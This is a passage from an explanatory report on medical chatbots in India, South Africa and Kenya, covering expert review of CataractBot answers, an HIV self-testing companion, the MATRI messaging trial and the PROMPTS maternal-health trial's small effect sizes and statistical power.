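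At an Indian eye hospital, experts check the answers that CataractBot gives to people having cataract surgery. The patient gets a reply immediately, and a doctor or hospital coordinator later confirms or corrects it. Staff add the corrections to the chatbot's documents. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 weeks of use by 318 patients and attendants. Seven experts checked about 92% of the replies and rated about 85% of the medical answers accurate. Performance improved by 19% as the corrections accumulated, which reduced the experts' work.

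The users sent 1,992 messages, about 12 a day. At PROMPTS' volume, spending two minutes checking each answer would take 500 hours a day, which would require more than 60 nurses on eight-hour shifts. Checking every answer suits a small service or the first weeks of a large one. It also works better for cataract surgery, which hospitals plan in advance, than for emergency contraception, where a correction the next day may be too late.

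In South Africa, an HIV-prevention chatbot from Audere, a non-profit that develops digital health tools, answers questions on WhatsApp, guides users through an HIV self-test and counsels them before and after it. On a linked website, health workers see a summary of each conversation, the software's reading of the test, an HIV risk score and a list of follow-up tasks. They can then contact users without knowing their names. Summaries are quicker to read than full conversations, but health workers cannot act on a danger sign that a summary leaves out.

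Bokolo, Govathson and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Care from Anywhere*, tested the tools in the mostly urban province of Gauteng. The 97 young women rated the companion's ease of use at an average of 87.7 out of 100, where 68 is the usual benchmark. Their stated intentions to seek HIV care did not change significantly, although the paper's discussion describes an increase. The study was too small to detect modest changes. The 41 women who tried the self-test received made-up results, so the study cannot show what a young woman would do after a real positive test. One participant raised the possibility of suicide after a result and said that a doctor could provide counselling.

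The study also tested the website with 44 health workers on simulated cases. Most found it easy to use, but 23% worried about their workflow and about coping with more clients. Some feared that a client who returned under a new name would end up with two records. But the young women valued the companion because it did not ask for their real names. Giving each user a random code would let staff link her conversations without learning who she is, though she might lose the code or a relative might find it.

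### What MATRI's pilot measured

In Nivi's randomised trial, which began on 27 February 2026, Jha and colleagues found that people assigned to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages per person in 14 days as those assigned to the older system (excluding greetings, button presses and simple acknowledgements). Among people who wrote at all, the average was 5.3 messages with MATRI and 3.6 with the older system. The share of people who wrote at all differed slightly early on but was almost the same after 30 days (25.4% with MATRI and 25.2% with the older system).

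More use doesn't show that a chatbot is safe or improves health, because people may send more messages when the answers are helpful or when they have to ask again, as the mothers who kept texting PROMPTS did. Jha and colleagues partly addressed this by having software classify the messages without information about which system had received them. MATRI's users sent 1.62 times as many messages about maternal health per person and 1.74 times as many that included personal details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, so the extra messages were not mostly idle chat. But a woman who repeats her symptoms because the chatbot misunderstood her would also raise both counts.

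MATRI's users sent 0.376 messages per person about a specific symptom or condition, compared with 0.239 for users of the older system. Among 15,000 users, that is about 2,000 extra messages in two weeks, some of which will describe emergencies. An operator that replaces a menu with a language model should therefore plan to staff more triage, even if it gains no new users.

### Whether PROMPTS changed what women did

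The best evidence on knowledge and care-seeking comes from the Kenyan trial. Vatsa and colleagues recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in eight counties. At half the facilities, chosen at random, staff invited women to join PROMPTS, and about 85% of those invited said they had joined. Interviewers phoned participants late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after birth.

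The trial combined the women's answers into six scores and measured the differences between groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual women's scores vary.

| Outcome | Difference in favour of PROMPTS |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 |
| Preparation for birth | 0.08 |
| Routine care-seeking | 0.07 |
| Newborn care | 0.09 |
| Content of care after birth | 0.06 |
| Seeking care for danger signs | No significant difference (95% interval −0.01 to 0.08) |

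These gains are small. A difference of 0.08 would move a typical woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. They are still worthwhile if the service is cheap and reaches hundreds of thousands of women. Williams mentions a much larger figure, a rise of roughly 27% in care-seeking, but it comes from a presentation by Jacaranda's staff, and the randomised trial is stronger evidence.

The result for danger signs matters most for guardrails, because an urgent flag is meant to get a woman to care in time. The interval includes a benefit as large as the others, so the trial does not show whether PROMPTS works in emergencies. Women reported their own behaviour, and those in the comparison group could join PROMPTS independently. The trial also tested the whole service, including reminders and 10 to 40 informational messages a month during pregnancy, so it cannot separate the effect of the helpdesk.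 All the women had access to a phone and were already attending a clinic, whereas many users of a sexual health chatbot will not be attending one.

The trial was too small to detect effects on health outcomes, and for deaths a larger one would have to be enormous. Suppose 400 in every 100,000 women die in pregnancy or childbirth, and a service cuts this by a fifth, to 320. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of women needed in each group is about:

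*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.004 and *p*₂ = 0.0032, *n* is about 88,000 in each group, or 176,000 women in all. Assigning whole clinics instead of individual women would raise the number. PROMPTS has enough users for such a trial, but few other services do.

A smaller service can study what happens after its chatbot sends a user to hospital. Jacaranda already tracks the share of its referrals that succeed. An operator could call each referred user at a time she has agreed to and ask whether she went, how long the journey took, what it cost and what the clinician found. Fifty such calls would reveal problems such as a wrong phone number, a clinic that turns unmarried women away or a rule that sends healthy women on long journeys, though they would not prove that the chatbot saves lives.
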